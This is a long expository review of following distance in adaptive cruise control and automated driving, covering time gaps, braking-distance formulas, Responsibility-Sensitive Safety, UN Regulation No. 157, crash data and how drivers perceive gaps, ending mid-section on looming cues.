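# Perceived and objective safety in automated driving: following distance and driver acceptance

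## Following distance, driver assistance and two meanings of "safe"

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind a slower vehicle. It reached the market in the 1990s, and most car models now offer it. ACC is one of the advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which warn, brake, steer or keep distance while the driver remains responsible. The gap a system keeps must be long enough for the car to stop in time. It must also suit the driver, who can otherwise override the system with the accelerator or turn it off.

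An early adaptive cruise control system on the Lincoln MKT crossover had three gap settings. The *2010 MKT Owners Guide* lists them as "Sporty" (1.0 seconds), "Normal" (1.5 seconds) and "Comfort" (2.3 seconds), or about 26, 40 and 60 metres at 60 mph. One driver may find 60 metres far too long because other vehicles can cut in, while another may find 26 metres alarming.

People who keep the distance themselves differ about as much. In *Steady-State Car-Following Time Gaps*, Loulizi, Bichiou and Rakha (2019) analysed about ten hours of car-following by seven people who drove instrumented cars on their everyday trips, on one 13-kilometre stretch of road near Washington, D.C. In steady following at 90 to 108 km/h, a range that includes 60 mph, the closest follower averaged 0.98 seconds and the most distant 1.68. The sample is tiny, but nobody in it averaged anything near the Lincoln's longest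 setting, and one person averaged slightly less than its shortest. These people were not consistent either. Above 108 km/h, the same close follower left gaps ranging from 0.48 to 2.99 seconds.

### Metres, seconds and "headway"

The distance gap is the clear road between the rear of the vehicle ahead and the front of the following vehicle. The time gap is that distance divided by the following vehicle's speed. At 60 mph a car covers 26.8 metres a second, so a distance gap of 40 metres is a time gap of 40 ÷ 26.8, or about 1.5 seconds. At 30 mph, a time gap of 1.5 seconds is only about 20 metres.

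Time to collision is instead the distance divided by the closing speed. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows to 50 mph while the follower stays at 60. The closing speed is 10 mph, about 4.5 metres a second, which would close the 40-metre gap in roughly 9 seconds. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, time to collision is infinite, even for a car five metres behind a lorry. It becomes finite as soon as the lorry brakes, so a long time to collision does not prove that the gap is sensible.

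In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) connect the two measures by describing the time gap as the time left before a crash if the vehicle in front stopped suddenly and the follower kept its speed. This scenario is harsher than most emergencies because real vehicles take some distance to stop.

Many studies report "headway". Strictly, time headway runs from front bumper to front bumper and so includes a vehicle's length, but many authors use the word to mean the time gap, which excludes it. A car 4.5 metres long adds 0.17 seconds at 60 mph and 0.34 seconds at 30 mph, which is a lot when neighbouring settings on a Lincoln differ by half a second. *A systematic review of definitions of motor vehicle headways* (Biswas, Friswell and colleagues, 2021) examined 110 articles and found that just under half explained the term well enough for someone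 else to reproduce the measurement. It recommends leaving vehicle length out.

### How ACC holds a gap

A radar typically measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the speedometer supplies the car's own speed. On an open road, the controller holds the set speed. When a slower vehicle comes into range, the controller switches to following it. ISO 15622, the international performance standard for ACC, treats speed control and following as separate states, alongside "off" and "stand-by". A draft fourth edition will replace the 2018 version.

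In following, the controller compares the gap it has with the gap the driver chose. One of the simplest models that Korbmacher and colleagues discuss comes down to a single line:

acceleration = (clear distance ÷ T − own speed) ÷ τ

Here T is the chosen time gap and τ (tau) is a response time, both in seconds. Dividing the clear distance by T gives the speed at which that distance would match the chosen gap. If a car is travelling at 26.8 metres per second, 36 metres behind another, and T is 1.5 seconds, the right speed is 24 metres per second. The car is 2.8 metres per second too fast, so with a τ of 2 seconds it brakes gently, at 1.4 metres per second squared. A smaller τ would correct the gap sooner but feel rougher.

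Gentle responses can let disturbances grow along a line of cars. In this model, a disturbance dies out along the line only if T is at least twice τ, and the values above don't meet that condition. Commercial controllers are more elaborate and proprietary, but track tests suggest they have the same problem. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in Sweden that put the response times of ACC cars at 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. In another experiment, with eight vehicles in a row, a 6 mph dip in speed grew to 19 mph by the end of the line. The last car fell below the minimum speed at which its ACC could work, and the system disengaged.

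Driver assistance systems aim for a fixed time gap rather than a fixed distance because a constant time gap can keep traffic stable and leaves the same time to react at any speed. Research in the mid-1990s showed that a constant distance cannot keep traffic stable. Human drivers also keep a roughly constant time gap, usually between 1 and 2 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues give the range in the ISO standard as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, close to the Lincoln's range.

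Both pedals take priority over the assistance, but they have different effects. On the Lincoln, pressing the brake ends the assistance, though the set speed stays in memory. This is a disengagement, a term that also covers cases where the system shuts itself off, as in the eight-car test. Pressing the accelerator is an override, in which the driver's input takes priority while the system stays active. The owner's guide warns that the ACC will not brake to keep the car clear of the vehicle ahead during an override. The guide also makes the driver responsible for choosing a gap that suits the conditions. The car starts each trip with the last gap chosen, so a gap chosen for a dry road may still be set when the road is wet.

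### Who has to watch the road

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its levels describe how people and machines divide the driving. Systems that only warn the driver fall outside the taxonomy because the driver still does all the driving. ACC on its own is Level 1: it controls speed and following distance, while the driver steers, watches the traffic and is responsible for the result.

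Level 2, or partial automation, combines distance keeping with steering. The driver may have little to do with hands or feet, but must supervise constantly and remains as responsible as before. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all the driving under limited conditions, such as on motorways. The driver does not have to supervise constantly, but must be ready to take over on request. Schrauth, Funk and colleagues (2021) draw the dividing line at Level 3 because, from that level on, the driver does not have to drive during parts of a journey.

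At Levels 1 and 2, the driver is supposed to be watching the gap to the vehicle ahead. At Level 3, the person in the driving seat may be reading, and may not notice a short gap until they look up. A finding about one level is therefore weak evidence about another, and most of the research on gaps concerns ACC.

### Being safe and feeling safe

Objective safety is the actual chance and severity of a crash. ESRA's *Subjective safety*, a report from a European survey of road users, takes deaths as the ultimate measure. Deaths are far too rare to measure the safety of one gap setting on one model of car, so researchers usually estimate it from near misses and braking calculations. Even for partial automation as a whole, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* that a formal assessment would need much more data than existed.

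Perceived safety is how safe a driver or passenger feels, as shown by ratings, reports or behaviour. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Among the definitions that Nordhoff and colleagues collected, one describes it as a belief about whether automated vehicles will affect one's well-being, and another as a climate in which people feel relaxed, safe and comfortable. *Factors Influencing the Perception of Safety in Automated Vehicles Interiors* (Fischer, Holder and colleagues, 2022) describes a mental comparison between the risk a person perceives and the risk that person will accept. Under this last definition, two drivers who judge a one-second gap equally risky can still differ in how safe they feel, because one accepts more risk. If the definition includes comfort, a study will find that comfortable drivers feel safe partly because of how it defined the term.

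The questions drivers are asked are ambiguous in the same way. Nordhoff and colleagues tested six statements on drivers of Level 2 cars and kept three, about feeling safe, relaxed and (scored in reverse) anxious. "Relaxed" was most closely related to the underlying scale. They dropped the statement about concern for one's general safety because it fitted too poorly. The scale therefore measures something closer to ease than to a judgement of risk.

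Questionnaires also either interrupt the event or come after it. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) lists devices that record the feeling as it happens, including a slider used by people following a car through fog and a finger-pressure sensor. In one simulator study, peak finger pressure agreed well with the ratings people gave after each critical event. In another, on comfort, separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable than continuous pressing. All of these methods still rely on self-report. According to the paper, reading the feeling from people's faces did not work.

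Trust is distinct from perceived safety, though the two often occur together. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because trust concerns the system and perceived safety concerns the situation, a driver may feel unsafe precisely because they fully trust an ACC to hold a time gap of 1.0 seconds. Comfort is a third concept, which includes the smoothness of the ride and what *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) calls spatial comfort, the room that people like to have around them. A person's comfort threshold is the time gap below which they begin to report discomfort or risk.

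The evidence that people distinguish feeling safe from trusting the car is suggestive at best. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of an experiment with partial automation. Ratings of "safe" tended to rise as the car's motion became less jerky, while ratings of "trust" were linked to how far the car's path deviated. Both rose with the time spent overtaking. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reports a more telling observation, that some Tesla users felt safe even when the car braked or changed lanes unexpectedly, because they trusted it as the better driver.

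A survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, with 1,137 usable responses, produced results compatible with this. Perceived safety was linked only indirectly, through trust, to how often people said they used the automation. But the researchers assumed in advance that perceived safety influences trust. Others have modelled the relationship in the opposite direction, and a single survey cannot establish which is right.

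### Measuring acceptance

Acceptance is willingness to use a system, and researchers measure it by attitudes, stated intentions or actual use. To measure attitudes, they usually use a scale from Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard's *A simple procedure for the assessment of acceptance of advanced transport telematics* (1997). People rate the system on nine pairs of opposites, such as useful and useless or nice and annoying. Five pairs give a usefulness score and four a satisfaction score. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2021), in *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement*, examined 128 publications that applied the scale, most of them simulator studies, with a median of 32 participants. Only two of ten statistical analyses recovered the two separate scores. When a study reports that drivers find ACC "useful but not satisfying", both scores may therefore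 reflect one general opinion of the system.

The best-known technology acceptance model, UTAUT2, is meant to explain people's intention to use a product through factors such as expected benefit, expected effort, enjoyment and the views of other people. *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance of conditionally automated (L3) cars* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues) applied it to 9,118 drivers in eight European countries. These measures may also overlap. *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars* (De Winter and Nordhoff, 2022) analysed answers to 41 questions about Level 3 cars from 18,590 people in 17 countries, who had read a description of the cars. A single statistical factor accounted for 55% of the variation, and "I would feel safe", "I would trust" and "I intend to use" were all related to it almost equally strongly. This was partly due to haste, since the factor was stronger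 among people who rushed through the questionnaire, but it explained nearly half the variation even among the slowest. When such a survey finds that perceived safety predicts acceptance, it may have measured the same general liking for the cars twice.

Logs of everyday use avoid that problem. In a field operational test, ordinary people drive instrumented cars on their own trips for weeks or months. The recordings show when drivers switched ACC on, which gap setting they chose and when they overrode it, but not why they did so.

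Lee and See explain why these measures can disagree. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions become behaviour only if circumstances allow. A driver who likes ACC and means to use it may not do so during a week of city traffic. Zoellick and colleagues' table includes an online survey of 387 people about driver assistance, in which the attitude scale correlated at 0.89 with intention to use. In a study of a speed-limiting system with 18 participants, the scale correlated with usage at only 0.23 and 0.52. The exact size of the drop means little because the systems differ and the second sample is very small. Still, one would expect attitude to correlate more strongly with intention than with usage, because people report attitude and intention on the same questionnaire.

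### Four cases

Put the feeling and the fact side by side and there are four combinations.

| | The gap is actually safe | The gap is actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The driver feels safe | The driver uses the system, with good reason | The driver relies on a gap that is too short (misuse) |
| The driver feels unsafe | The driver gives up help that was sound (disuse) | The driver brakes, picks a longer gap or switches off, rightly |

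The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. Lee and See trace misuse to overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and disuse to distrust, where trust falls short of it. Misuse is the more dangerous of the two because nothing prompts the driver to act. ESRA makes the general point that people who feel too safe may take less care, so more perceived safety may not always be good.

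Sources disagree about how closely perceived and objective safety are related. ESRA assumes that the relationship is only minor, while Nordhoff and colleagues call it close. In *Subjective and Objective Safety*, Sørensen and Mosslemi (2009) reviewed 125 road-safety measures and judged that 78 improved both kinds of safety for vulnerable road users, while 25 improved one and reduced the other. Those assessments are largely theoretical and concern roads, so the pattern may be different for gap settings.

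The table also omits disuse caused by impatience rather than fear. The Lincoln driver who finds 60 metres absurd is safe and feels safe, but presses the accelerator anyway. While the pedal is down, the ACC will not brake for the car ahead.

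## How much distance a following car needs

Suppose the car in front brakes hard to a stop. The car behind keeps its speed for a moment, because its driver or computer needs time to respond, and then brakes too. It avoids a crash if it can stop within the initial gap plus the front car's stopping distance.

A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v travels v² ÷ 2b before it stops. So the follower needs

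gap = v_r × t + v_r² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

where v_r and b_r are the speed and braking rate of the rear car, v_f and b_f are those of the front car, and t is the rear car's response time.

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel. The follower then needs only the distance it covers before it responds. With a response time of 1.0 seconds, that is 30 × 1.0 = 30 metres, a time gap of 1.0 seconds. This gap is the same whether both cars brake gently or hard.

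If they don't brake alike, the sum changes a good deal. For two cars at the same speed v, the time gap needed is

time gap = t + (v ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ b_r − 1 ÷ b_f)

The time gap a following car needs includes its response time, which is the same at every speed, and an allowance for braking less hard than the car ahead, which grows with speed. If the follower brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the leader at 8, the allowance is 0.3 seconds at 15 metres per second and 0.6 at 30. ACC keeps a fixed time gap, so it leaves a little more margin in town than on a motorway.

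This calculation determines whether the cars collide, but not how hard. In the equal-braking case, where both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, a follower that starts only 2 metres behind hits the leader almost at once, before their speeds have diverged much, at a closing speed of 5.7 metres per second. If it starts 15 metres behind, the closing speed is 8 metres per second, and at 29 metres it is 4. A longer gap therefore does not always make a crash milder, although it does let the follower avoid a crash in more emergencies.

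### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this kind of calculation into a rule for driverless cars. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving technology. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and presented it as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and the minimum distance for that is

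d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_max,accel × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_max,accel)² ÷ (2 × a_min,brake) − v_f² ÷ (2 × a_max,brake)

or zero, if the sum comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d_min: the smallest safe distance from the rear of the front car to the front of the rear car
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho): the rear car's response time
- a_max,accel: the most the rear car might accelerate during that response time
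- a_min,brake: the least braking the rear car will apply once it has responded
- a_max,brake: the most braking the front car might apply

Unlike the simple formula, this one allows for a follower that is still speeding up when the emergency begins. It also assumes the gentlest braking expected of the follower and the hardest expected of the leader.

In another example, both cars again travel at 30 metres per second. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at no less than 4 metres per second squared, while the leader brakes at no more than 8. The four terms are then 15, 0.25, 120.1 and 56.3 metres. Subtracting the fourth from the sum of the first three gives a distance of about 79 metres, or a time gap of 2.6 seconds. This is more than two and a half times the distance in the equal-braking example, even though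 the follower responds in half the time.

Repeating the calculation with other values shows that the braking assumptions account for most of this. Accelerations and braking rates are in metres per second squared.

| Response time | Acceleration during it | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Gap at 30 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0 | 8 | 8 | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 2 | 8 | 8 | 19 m | 0.6 s |
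| 0.5 s | 2 | 6 | 8 | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| 0.5 s | 2 | 4 | 8 | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| 1.0 s | 2 | 4 | 8 | 103 m | 3.4 s |
| 0.5 s | 2 | 3 | 8 | 119 m | 4.0 s |

Doubling the response time from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds adds 24 metres. Halving the follower's braking from 8 to 4 adds 60.

The last row uses 3 metres per second squared because people usually brake no harder than that, although any modern car can. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) cites a measurement of 3.0 from everyday driving on an inner-city ring road, and warns against assuming that every driver will brake as hard as possible in an emergency, or brake at all.

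Once the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the follower to keep within the acceleration limit during the response time, then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never run into the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never brakes harder than a_max,brake and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for two cars driving in the same direction. Such proofs hold only under their assumptions. The guarantee no longer applies if, for example, the leader hits a wall and stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

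In the worst case, where the leader stops instantly, the follower in the example would need a gap of 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that such driving would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and conclude that regulators should settle on reasonable values. Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, is an example of extreme caution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 test runs in which the system followed a vehicle that eventually stopped, sometimes braking at up to 7 metres per second squared. The system never hit the vehicle, but its median time headway while cruising was 8.5 seconds, which most motorists would consider absurdly long.

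Even within one regulatory framework, the required distance depends on the values chosen. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the parameters of a model that follows UN Regulation No. 157, which covers a form of conditional automation. They include a response time of 0.75 seconds, maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared for the follower and 7 for the leader, and a gap of 2 metres at standstill. With these values, the simple formula gives a distance of 35 metres at 30 metres per second. The paper also lists a comfortable braking value of 4 metres per second squared for the follower, and using it instead of the maximum increases the distance to 73 metres.

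A gap is "objectively safe" in this sense only for the worst case that someone has chosen to assume. The actual risk of a crash also depends on how often lead cars brake as hard as that worst case assumes. A driver who stays 40 metres behind another car at 30 metres per second breaks the RSS rule in the example, but may drive this way for years without a crash.

### What regulators and road authorities require

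The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-like roads. For speeds up to 60 km/h it sets a minimum time gap that rises with speed. These are the figures for cars and vans:

| Speed | Minimum time gap | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m |
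| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m |

Buses and lorries need longer gaps than cars, from 1.2 seconds at 7.2 km/h to 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, up to the system's limit of 130 km/h, the car must keep the following distance required by the country it is in. An approved car could therefore keep different gaps at 100 km/h on either side of a border.

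The time gap in the table rises steadily with speed, as the braking formula predicts. From 10 km/h upwards, the formula matches the table almost exactly if the response time is 1.0 seconds and the follower brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the leader at 8. The match may be a coincidence, though the regulation uses 5 metres per second squared elsewhere as the point at which braking becomes an emergency manoeuvre. With the RSS values from the example, the required distance at 60 km/h would be about 30 metres, slightly more than the legal minimum.

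Besides keeping the minimum gap, the system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at full force. Separate rules apply instead if that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. If something else temporarily shortens the gap, the car must restore it at the next opportunity without braking harshly.

ACC is subject to a looser standard, ISO 15622. Its 2018 edition requires the shortest setting a driver can select to be at least 0.8 seconds. For speeds above 8 metres per second (29 km/h), the system must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues combine these two rules when they give the standard's range as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, but the standard allows settings above 2.2 seconds, and some cars offer them. It also lets the gap drop below 0.8 seconds temporarily while the system adjusts. The fourth edition is still a draft, and ISO's members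 are being asked for comments.

At 30 metres per second, a setting of 0.8 seconds gives a gap of 24 metres, which is enough if both cars brake equally hard and the follower responds within 0.8 seconds. The standard can be lenient because the driver is assumed to be watching the road and able to brake, whereas a system under Regulation No. 157 has to respond without the driver's help.

Human drivers mostly get a rule of thumb. Li, Chen and colleagues report in *Tradeoffs between safe/comfortable headways versus mobility-enhancing headways in an automated driving environment* that France, the Netherlands and Hong Kong recommend 2 seconds, and that Sweden uses 1 second as a critical threshold. California's driving manual recommended 3 seconds in 2001. At 30 metres per second, 2 seconds is 60 metres. If the follower takes 1.0 seconds to respond, that gap is enough to avoid a collision when the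 leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at a little over 5. That gap would not satisfy RSS with the values above.

### The gaps people keep

Most drivers in dense traffic follow more closely than the two-second rule allows. In December 1999, detectors under Highway 101, south of San Francisco, recorded rush-hour time gaps of between 1 and 2 seconds at speeds from 20 to 50 mph. Outside the rush hour the gaps varied much more, but the shortest were still about 1 second, even when drivers had plenty of room to hang back.

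The detectors averaged their readings over 30 seconds, so the limit applies to groups of cars, and individual cars follow more closely. Treiterer and Nemeth (1970) found that nearly half the headways on an interstate highway were between 1 and 2 seconds and more than a fifth were under 1 second. The close follower in the Virginia and Washington road study by Loulizi and colleagues averaged 0.98 seconds, which would not have been unusual on that highway.

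Car makers offer settings in roughly this range. Raju, Schakel and colleagues (2022), in *Car-Following Properties of a Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control System*, collected figures from owners' manuals. A Nissan Leaf has settings of about 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, a Hyundai Kona 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 seconds, and a Mercedes S-Class 1 or 2 seconds. A Volvo V40 goes up to 3 seconds. Tesla offers seven settings but does not give the times in its manual. On most of these cars, the shortest setting is about as close as a typical rush-hour driver gets, and well under what authorities in France or the Netherlands advise.

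People can keep gaps like these without crashing partly because the car ahead seldom brakes as hard as it can. When it does slow down, an attentive driver has often seen brake lights further up the road and has already lifted off the accelerator. Alert drivers also respond to an emergency within about 1 to 2 seconds, but the gaps they keep are in the same range, which leaves little time to spare. Drivers typically look away from the road for 1 to 1.5 seconds to check a mirror or adjust something in the car, and one glance at the wrong moment can use up the whole gap.

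### Do short gaps cause crashes?

Short following distances must cause some rear-end collisions, since a follower with no room cannot stop. Rear-end collisions made up about 24% of American accidents involving two or more vehicles in 1990. How the risk changes between gaps of, say, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds is much harder to establish, because the police may record that one car ran into another but usually do not record the gap a few seconds earlier. Testing a gap setting on the road is also impractical, at least for measuring deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and calculate that a driverless system would need to drive more than 30 million miles to show that it was no worse.

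Comparing the crash rates of close followers and other drivers also would not show how dangerous short gaps are, because the two groups differ in other ways. On Highway 101, drivers in the faster lanes generally left shorter gaps when traffic allowed them to choose, so if they crash more, speed may be the cause. Dense traffic also shortens everyone's gaps and gives drivers ahead more reasons to brake. But van Winsum and Heino (1996) found in a driving simulator that people who followed closely tended to be better at judging and applying the right amount of braking. A 1-second gap may therefore be less dangerous for them than for drivers who avoid it, which would make short gaps look safer than they are for most people.

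Near misses are more common than crashes, but researchers often identify them by a low time to collision, which misses a car that sits 10 metres behind another at the same speed. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure that covers such cases. At each moment, it calculates the smallest gap that would remain if the leader braked now, and counts a hypothetical collision if that gap is zero or less. The result again depends on assumptions, which the paper acknowledges by trying response times of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds and a range of braking rates for both cars. With equal braking, a car 31 metres behind another at 30 metres per second just avoids a collision if the response time is 1.0 seconds, but not if it is 1.5. Such a measure can rank situations by risk, but it can't supply the missing crash rate.

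The case against short gaps is therefore based mainly on physics. A shorter gap reduces the safety margin, but we don't know how many crashes an extra half-second would prevent.

### What changes when ACC keeps the gap

A machine does not get bored or distracted, so it might be expected to need less room than a person. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) does improve on human following in some respects. Raju and colleagues cite tests of 22 cars with commercial ACC in which speed and headway generally varied less than in human driving. According to *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, other research suggests that ACC at its default setting also keeps a longer distance than most drivers do.

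But ACC responds only about as quickly as a human driver, according to both the tests of 22 cars and a road test in which Raju and colleagues drove two Nissan Leafs in convoy on Dutch provincial roads. The road test was a pilot of a single model on one day in light traffic, and it used only the short and medium distance settings because other cars kept cutting in at the long one. ACC also reacts to the vehicle directly ahead and cannot detect traffic slowing further down the road, as a person often can. As a result, the 22 cars sometimes braked or accelerated very sharply.

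ACC also brakes less hard than the car can. ISO 15622 requires the maker to state the system's "limited deceleration capabilities" in the owner's manual. Suppose an ACC responds after 1.0 seconds and brakes at up to 3 metres per second squared. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds at 30 metres per second, it can cope with a leader that brakes to a stop at up to about 3.3 metres per second squared. If the leader brakes harder than that, the driver or another system has to intervene. The standard doesn't require ACC to react to stationary or very slow objects, so the driver may have to brake for a stationary queue without its help.

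That driver may react more slowly than one who was driving all along. At 30 metres per second, every extra second of delay uses up 30 metres, which is more than the gap at the shortest permitted setting. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues, in which drivers who took over from automatic steering drove less steadily and had less time to collision than people who had been steering themselves. Partial automation adds automatic steering to ACC, so this is weaker evidence about ACC alone.

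A line of ACC cars has a further problem, string instability, which the United Nations regulation defines as a following vehicle amplifying a disturbance in the speed of the vehicle in front. In the simple controller described earlier, where T is the chosen time gap and τ the response time, this happens whenever T is less than twice τ, and it gets worse as T gets shorter. If τ is 2 seconds and the leader's speed rises and falls at the frequency that is amplified most, each car enlarges the swing by about 12% at a gap of 2.2 seconds, 28% at 1.5 seconds and 51% at 1.0 second. At a gap of 1.0 second, the second follower's speed varies more than twice as much as the leader's. A driver near the front may notice nothing, while one further back has to brake hard for no visible reason, and the short gaps that amplify the disturbance most also leave the least room to brake.

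Real cars show the same tendency. Raju and colleagues describe a test in which Gunter and colleagues drove more than 1,200 miles with a fleet that included seven car models with ACC, from two makers. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found all seven string unstable. Longer gaps help, but the available settings may not be long enough. With the response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds measured in Sweden, the simple controller would need a time gap of at least 3.4 seconds to damp a disturbance, which is longer than any setting in the owners' manuals that give gaps in seconds.

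### Do ACC and partial automation reduce crashes?

The best recent crash data are for a different system, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which acts only when a collision looks imminent. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of car makers and the US government, linked equipment lists for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. It found that cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often, and that the reduction was 55% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, found a 57% reduction in such injury crashes among General Motors cars. To allow for differences in how much people drive, it compared these crashes with ones that the equipment should not affect, such as being hit from behind.

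These large effects come from braking promptly at the last moment rather than from keeping a longer gap. Neither study gives a figure for ACC. PARTS examined lane centering, the steering half of partial automation, but only for crashes in which a single car left the road. Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and cars that also had lane centering had 4.4% fewer, so lane centering showed no obvious further benefit. The PARTS data also covered only which systems were factory-fitted, not which ones the driver had switched on.

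The evidence on ACC itself is mixed. IIHS (2024) summarised research on two makers' cars, including insurance claims analysed by its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Among BMW and Mini vehicles, claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property were 13% lower with forward collision warning and AEB, and 25% lower when the car also had ACC. Among Nissan Rogues, claims were 8% lower with warning and AEB, and adding ACC brought no further reduction. Partial automation brought no significant further benefit for either maker. If most claims come from slow collisions on ordinary streets, where few people use ACC, a benefit on motorways might not show in the total.

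Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tested this objection with police reports, which let her separate motorways from other roads. Compared with Nissan Rogues without any crash avoidance features, those with warning and AEB had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, those with ACC as well had 54% fewer, and those with partial automation had 62% fewer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have it on. It was also largest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. The buyers may have differed too. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience, not a safety feature, which seems fair for these cars, though they date from 2013 to 2019.

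Newer cars do better, but the reason is less clear. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), HLDI compared equipment packages on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Cars with AEB alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Those with the fullest package, which included ACC, had 39% fewer. That package also included a more advanced version of AEB and automatic braking in reverse, which prevents many collisions in car parks, so the comparison doesn't show whether ACC contributed to the reduction.

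News reports suggest the opposite. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, which covers 2015 to August 2025, found that reports cited distracted driving in 29% of crashes involving these vehicles and 10% of other crashes, and speeding in 24% and 13%. The distraction figure is consistent with the concern that supervising drivers stop paying attention. However, journalists have an obvious reason to mention distraction when the car was driving itself, and shares of crashes do not show whether these cars crash more often.

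Cars that drive without human supervision have a much better record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless (Level 4) cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. So automated following can be very safe. But these cars use different sensors and software from cars with ACC and don't depend on a driver to step in, so the figure should not be used to advertise ACC.

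### ACC and speed

Drivers may offset part of any safety gained from ACC's steadier gap by driving faster. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) lent 40 drivers around Boston a car for about four weeks, either a Range Rover Evoque with ACC or a Volvo S90 with both ACC and partial automation. In free-flowing traffic, drivers sped 95% of the time with ACC and 77% of the time without it. With lane centering added, they sped 96% of the time, compared with 77% without the systems. IIHS describes the difference as a 24% higher likelihood of speeding on limited-access highways with the systems on.

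They also exceeded the limit by slightly more. The difference was greatest where the limit was 55 mph, at just over 1 mph. Using a common formula, IIHS estimates that this difference raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. This estimate is based on speed alone, because the researchers did not study crashes. ACC may not be the whole cause, since people may switch it on when the road is clear and they want to go fast. The buttons may also have contributed, because they changed the set speed in steps of 5 mph, which made it easy to overshoot.

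Higher speed also increases the distance a following car needs. With the RSS values used above, going from 30 to 31 metres per second raises the required distance by 4.6 metres, but an ACC holding a 2.6-second gap adds only 2.6 metres. Some of the drivers who went faster may have chosen a longer gap setting to compensate, but the study did not account for gap settings.

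## How drivers judge whether a gap is safe

Whether a gap is long enough depends partly on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake, which the following driver cannot see. The driver can tell very clearly that a gap is shrinking by watching the back of that vehicle and the road surface moving past, but these cues are much less useful for judging whether a steady gap is too short.

### What the driver sees

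A car 1.8 metres wide covers about 1.7 degrees of the driver's view at 60 metres and 3.4 degrees at 30. A driver who knows roughly how big the vehicle is can therefore judge its distance from the size of its image. In *Visual cues for manual control of headway*, Hosking, Davey and Kaiser (2013) had 12 people use a joystick to follow a computer-generated ball at whatever distance they thought safe. The size of the ball affected how far back they stayed.

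When the gap closes, the image grows, an effect called looming. The rate of growth is

growth = width × closing speed ÷ distance²

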